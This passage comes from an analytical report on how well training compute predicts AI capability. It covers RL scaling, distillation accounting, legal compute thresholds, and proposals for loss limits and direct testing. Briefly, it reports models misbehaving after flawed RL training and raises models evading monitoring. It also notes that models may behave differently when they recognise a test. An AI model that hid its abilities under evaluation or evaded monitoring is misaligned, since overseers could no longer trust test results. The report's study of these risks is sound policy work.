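R₀ is the score before RL, C is the RL compute, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as C grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The curve is S-shaped, and its ceiling is analogous to the floor in a pretraining loss curve.

The team compared many design choices and found that most of them, such as how to average the reward signal or in what order to present problems, changed how quickly the score approached the ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. A few did change the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and fell behind in long ones. Short runs can mislead comparisons of architectures in the same way. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL.

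The main test fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The run followed the forecast closely. A second test, on a mixture-of-experts model from Meta's Llama 4 family, extended a fit on 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000, with similar success.

These extrapolations cover factors of two and three, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs 10,000 times smaller. A curve of this shape is also easy to extend once it has begun to flatten. With made-up values of R₀ = 20%, A = 60%, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 hours, the score is 56% at 50,000 hours and 58% at 100,000, so a forecaster who predicted no change would be off by only two points. ScaleRL is good evidence that a stable RL recipe behaves regularly, but much weaker evidence that anyone can predict the result of an RL run a thousand times larger, or on a different set of problems.

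Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that RL yields little improvement for the compute it uses, even if the curve is regular. He compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, of its AIME score against RL compute and against answer-time compute. Both lines were roughly straight on a logarithmic compute axis, but the RL line was half as steep. Raising the score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times the answer-time compute, and would take about 10,000 times the RL compute.

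Earlier research suggests that about 1,000 times the answer-time compute improves a model as much as 100 times the pretraining compute, which is roughly one GPT generation. Since RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as answer-time compute for the same gain, it would take about 1,000,000 times the RL compute to match this.

Such multiples added little to total training compute at first because RL was so small. Making RL ten times larger adds 9% to the total when RL starts at 1% of pretraining, but makes the total 5.5 times as large when the two start out equal. Ord suggests that the returns are poor because the model learns from every token in pretraining, while in RL an answer of 10,000 tokens may yield a single bit of information, which is whether the answer was right.

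The evidence for Ord's slope is weak because it comes from one company's early recipe and one mathematics competition. The ScaleRL experiments show that recipes differ in how fast performance improves and how high it can go, so later recipes may do better. The best index scores also kept rising at about 14 points a year until mid-2026, by which time cheap increases in RL compute should have been running out. That doesn't refute Ord, because better pretraining contributed to the 2026 scores and companies may have spent more on RL. *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025) guessed that o3's RL run already used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, and that companies had room for perhaps 30 times more. By Ord's reckoning, a 30-fold increase is worth only about a quarter of a GPT generation.

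### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger teacher model assigns to each possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone because they show which other tokens would have been nearly as good. Training on synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote, is a looser version of this. In both cases, counting only the student's training compute leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

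Let N_S and D_S be the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T the teacher's. If the teacher processes all of the student's text, the full cost is

C = 6N_S·D_S + 2N_T·D_S + 6N_T·D_T.

Distillation uses compute to train the student, run the teacher's forward passes over the student's training text, and train the teacher. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, its forward passes alone take more than three times as much compute as training the student.

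DistilBERT, an early example of distillation that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. It was about 33 times as efficient as BERT if only its own training run counts. However, its total compute, including BERT's training, was higher than BERT's, and it performed slightly worse.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), an Apple study with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, put this trade-off into a formula. In simplified form,

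L_S = L_T + h·(A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ.

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. The bracket is the usual penalty for limited model size and training text, and h depends on how far the teacher's loss is below what the student could reach alone. A better teacher lowers L_T, but if it is too far ahead, h rises and the student ends up worse, so the best teacher for a small student is often not the strongest available.

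The study found that distillation beats ordinary training when a teacher already exists or will be shared by many students, but only up to an amount of student compute that grows with the student's size. If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is generally better. Much of distillation's apparent efficiency comes from not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

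Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released in December 2024, shows how far the count can stretch. GPT-4o wrote much of its training text, and Epoch AI estimates that producing it took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pretraining, which is an unusually high share. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's training compute, so the last line assumes that it equalled the estimate for GPT-4:

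| What the count includes | FLOP | Multiple of 6ND |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4's pretraining (14 billion parameters, about 10 trillion tokens) | 8.4 × 10²³ | 1 |
| The same, plus writing the synthetic text | 1.05 × 10²⁴ | 1.25 |
| The same, plus all of GPT-4o's training | about 2.2 × 10²⁵ | about 26 |

It isn't obvious how much of GPT-4o's training compute to count toward phi-4. Counting all of it seems excessive, since OpenAI trained GPT-4o to serve millions of people. Splitting it among 100 such uses would bring phi-4's total back to about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. In Microsoft's tests, phi-4 also scored higher than GPT-4o on GPQA (56% against 51%), so its ability in science can't be just a weaker copy of GPT-4o's. Microsoft's selection and filtering of the text must have contributed too, and counting operations wouldn't measure that contribution.

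Training compute estimates can leave out other compute in the same way. Developers train separate reward models to grade answers that no program can check, and the grading may cover millions of responses. Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute include pretraining and post-training but exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data.

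### Does counting every stage restore the relation?

Adding up compute across training stages does not explain the gap between GPT-4o and o3 that opened this section. If o1's reasoning training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and o3 used ten times as much RL compute as o1, as *What's going on with AI progress and trends* reports from OpenAI, then o3's total was at most about double GPT-4o's. Based on the Llama slopes, doubling compute would add 2 to 5 index points, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o.

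A weighted sum that counts each RL operation more heavily than each pretraining operation might do better. But the weight would have to be very large for o1 and shrink as RL grew, because each further gain requires multiplying the RL compute already used. It would also differ between competition mathematics, where RL helps greatly, and tasks like WeirdML, where Epoch AI found no visible effect. Even then, a weighted sum wouldn't account for how the gain from RL depends on the pretraining before it. In the ScaleRL experiments, the larger Llama 4 model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with about a sixth of the RL compute.

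The boundary between pretraining and RL may also be unreliable. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss would tempt developers to move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. A formula that weights the two stages separately would then give different results for the same training, depending on which stage developers assigned it to.

Anthropic has said publicly that total compute is a poor guide to the capability of its own models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms. Kaplan adds that total training compute is now a far worse indicator of capability than pretraining loss, even though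 loss misses everything RL contributes.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training, so uncounted RL can't explain it. The statement doesn't specify which models it covers, and Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that "most" is compatible with the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If they did, compute may still rank Anthropic's own models roughly correctly, even where it doesn't accurately predict how they compare with other developers' models.

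## How wrong can a capability estimate from compute be, and what follows for compute thresholds?

An estimate of capability from training compute can be off by the equivalent of a fivefold change in compute if the architecture is unknown, and by the equivalent of a several-hundredfold change if the model may have had reasoning training. Laws that select models by compute are subject to the same errors. The most serious errors occur below the legal threshold, where a capable model can go unexamined.

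### A worked example

As a hypothetical example based on the earlier estimates, suppose one developer trains a dense transformer with 10²⁵ FLOP and a rival tries to match it with a hybrid mixture-of-experts model. The experts cut the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 7 and the recurrent layers cut it by a factor of about 1.5, for a combined factor of 3 to 10.5.

Combined savings are usually smaller than their product. For the step from the LSTM to the modern transformer, Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. On a logarithmic scale, the measured gain was about 0.67 of the product. Shrinking the rival's savings in the same proportion gives

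3^0.67 ≈ 2.1 and 10.5^0.67 ≈ 4.8,

so the rival would need roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

How much to shrink the combined saving is a guess. For a smaller set of changes in the same study, multiplying the separate gains gave 3.55, but the gain in practice was only 1.33. Shrinking the rival's saving as severely would leave a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. But Moonshot AI measured Kimi Linear's gain of 1.16 on models that already used a mixture of experts, so that gain needs no shrinking. Counting it in full would give a total saving of 2.3 to 8.

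On GPQA Diamond, where scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold gap is worth 12 × log₁₀ 5 ≈ 8 points. Someone who read the rival's score off the dense model's trend would therefore expect a result up to 8 points too low. The error grows if the rival is also a year newer, or has had reasoning training that the dense model lacks:

| Difference between the models | Equivalent change in compute | GPQA Diamond points |
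|---|---|---|
| Hybrid MoE instead of dense | 2- to 5-fold | 4 to 8 |
| One year of better methods | about 3-fold | 6 |
| Reasoning training, as from GPT-4o to o1 | about 260-fold | 29 |

The rows add up to at most about 43 points, though this total counts some gains twice, because a year of better methods includes new architectures.

Post-training has by far the largest effect. At a threefold gain a year, better methods would take about five years to add the same 29 points, and even the highest estimate of yearly progress, 60-fold, would add only 21 in a year. But long reasoning helps unusually much on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's rough general estimate for reasoning methods is a tenfold saving in pretraining compute, equivalent to 12 points, which is not far above the upper estimate for architecture.

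GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 are a real pair that somewhat resembles the example. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an MoE model released a year after the version of GPT-4 that Epoch AI tested, scored 24 points higher than the compute figures implied. Architecture and a year of progress would account for up to 14 of those points. Training data, practice on similar questions, chance and uncertainty about GPT-4's compute could account for the rest. The uncertainty about GPT-4's compute alone spans about 9 points, as much as the whole architecture term.

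### Ranking, estimating and ruling out

Compute is most useful for ranking models. If two models come from the same year and had similar post-training, the one with ten times the compute is probably more capable, since a fivefold advantage in architecture can't close a tenfold gap in compute. Rankings are much less reliable if the models come from different years, as with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. If only one of the models has had reasoning training, compute is almost no help in predicting which will do better at mathematics.

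Estimating one model's level is harder. Even when the year and type of post-training are known, an error of a factor of five in either direction gives a range of 17 points on GPQA Diamond. That is precise enough for a rough forecast, but not to show whether a model has passed a particular level of skill.

Compute is least useful for ruling out a dangerous ability, because that requires an upper limit on what anyone could get out of the model, including by methods that don't exist yet. The closest thing to such a limit is the capability boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimated for each amount of compute, but new models exceeded it in mathematics. A developer could also train a model narrowly on a harmful skill and reach a high level with little compute, much as Phi-1.5 did on MMLU. Tools and longer reasoning can add abilities after training.

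Laws that set compute thresholds use training compute to estimate capability. They require models above the threshold to be examined and treat those below it as unlikely to be dangerous.

### The thresholds in law

Article 51(2) of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, as did a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force.

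The rules also differ in which compute they count. A recital to the AI Act counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. According to Epoch AI, the executive order left out synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. In 2024 they pointed out that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and that counting it would require developers to repeat the measurement for every modified version. The first reason has weakened as reinforcement learning has grown, but the second still holds.

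A compute threshold can exclude a model that is more capable than one it includes. DeepSeek-R1's base model took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and adding a fifth for reinforcement learning brings the total to about 4 × 10²⁴, well below both thresholds. Yet DeepSeek-R1 scores about 14 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index than GPT-4, whose estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the European threshold. Counting DeepSeek-R1's inactive parameters by mistake would put it above that threshold too.

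The higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP, has also missed frontier models, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

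### The case for a crude first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

They defend thresholds because compute has practical advantages that better proxies lack. A developer can calculate it before training starts, early enough to protect the model against theft during the run. Cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts small developers. At the chip prices they assumed, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, excluding staff and experiments.

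In their view, compute should only decide which models get a closer look. Tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs, and developers should be able to drop early precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. Most rules for AI, such as those on privacy or discrimination, shouldn't depend on compute.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is unsuited even to this limited role. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which makes fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons is that a count of training operations leaves out the compute a model uses when answering. Distillation also lets capable models stay below the threshold.

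Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misdescribes existing laws and overlooks the purpose of thresholds. A filter doesn't have to measure risk accurately if closer tests follow. This resolves the complaint about harmless models above the line, since they only undergo an extra test, but not the complaint about dangerous models below it, which get no further tests.

They also defend compute as hard to game, since a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. They regard using less compute through better methods as natural progress rather than evasion. But the result is the same for a regulator, because the rival in the worked example matches a model at the European line with a half to a fifth of the compute, whatever its developer's motives.

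Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker on how stable the relation is. Heim and Koessler expected any weakening to be gradual, but OpenAI released its first reasoning models the same year. In early 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described frontier AI laws as largely based on the assumption that more advanced AI comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's loss record fits that description up to the end of 2025. Its pretraining improved quickly again in 2026, so the assumption was incomplete but not obsolete.

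Heim and Koessler's case for keeping compute thresholds is still good, because reasoning training works best on a strong base model, and strong base models usually take a lot of compute. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models trained with the most compute. A threshold will probably catch most of the models that first reach a new level of capability and miss many of the efficient ones that reach it a year or two later. Thresholds are therefore more useful for giving governments early warning than for keeping a dangerous capability from spreading.

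### Which way should a threshold move?

Better methods are a reason to lower thresholds over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years to cover equally capable models.

The number of models above compute thresholds is a reason to raise the thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10²⁶ (both median estimates). The count grows faster each year, so a fixed threshold would give regulators more and more work. It would also cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper.

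No single compute threshold can satisfy both concerns. Suppose a regulator wants to catch every model that could match the dense model in the worked example. Allowing for a fivefold gain from architecture lowers the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Also allowing for a year of better methods lowers it to about 7 × 10²³, and adding a tenfold gain from post-training lowers it to about 7 × 10²². That threshold would include Llama-2 7B, a weak model by current standards. The last step is probably too cautious, since a weak base model gains less from reasoning training, but a threshold that fully allows for the errors would still catch many harmless models.

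Regulators should set a low compute threshold and attach light requirements to it. Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final requirements. Reporting a training run and carrying out a standard set of tests cost little compared with the run itself, so these requirements are reasonable even if most of the models they cover turn out to be less capable than their compute suggested. More expensive requirements should rest on better evidence of a model's capability.

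Thresholds also need regular revision. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared at the governor's request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold's value.

### Adjusting compute for efficiency

Effective compute is a model's actual compute multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain over a reference method. It would put the dense model and the model compared with it at the same level, as a regulator would want. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

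The multiplier is hard to determine. If the rival used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its multiplier is between 2 and 5, its effective compute is between 6 × 10²⁴ and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be on either side of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To narrow the range, the developer would have to train small versions of both designs and assume that the multiplier stays the same at full scale. The multiplier also depends on the test, as it did for Mamba-2, so a regulator would have to choose which ability to measure. A company that wanted to stay under the threshold would also have a reason to report a low multiplier.

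If better pretraining methods were the only problem, regulators could lower the threshold from time to time instead of doing these calculations, as Epoch AI notes. But nobody knows the right multiplier for reinforcement learning, synthetic data or distillation, or how the gains from each depend on the others.

### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, has proposed basing limits on loss instead of compute. He argues that loss would let developers compare their models and could inform shared safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal, under which developers would agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements". They would commit not to cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's methods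 of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test.

Loss reflects the efficiency gains that make compute a misleading measure of capability. The dense model and its rival would have about the same loss, even though one used up to five times as much compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss "directionally much better than just compute". Developers can also forecast loss from small runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so a limit based on loss could apply before training is complete.

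Losses reported by different companies are not directly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic use different test texts, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer also splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Without adjustment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, would appear to be far beyond a limit of 0.68 that OpenAI's best models have yet to reach. Measuring bits per byte on a shared text would solve most of these problems if every developer kept that text out of its training data. OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was not hard.

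Cheating is a more serious problem. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan argues that a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, with almost no downside. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most measures, but agrees that deliberately worsening it on a particular text would be easy. Compute is harder to game than loss, because a developer can only reduce it by finding better methods or accepting a weaker model.

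The main objection to a limit on loss is that loss doesn't capture the capability gained from reinforcement learning. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, even though o3 is more capable. Companies held back in pretraining could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents in which models misbehaved. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could find better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly once it was lifted.

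These objections rule out loss as the only limit, since capping loss does not cap capability. Loss could still usefully supplement compute, because a company with unusually efficient pretraining would have a notably low loss even if its compute looked modest.

### Testing the model itself

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan would still track loss but would also measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Only tests of this kind capture the combined effects of architecture, data and post-training. They are also the only direct evidence about a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems.

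However, a model can't be tested before training, so a developer has to decide how well to protect it before knowing what it can do. Early test results can also be too low. Heim and Koessler recommend testing models after fine-tuning and other improvements, so that evaluators see as much of their ability as possible, and repeating the tests periodically as those improvements accumulate.

Even a thorough test can't rule out an ability. A model may fail only because the evaluators lacked the right tools or prompts, and someone may find better ones after release. The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, and Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. A low score is therefore most convincing for a model that also had little training compute and a high loss, since such a model has less hidden ability for a better test to find.
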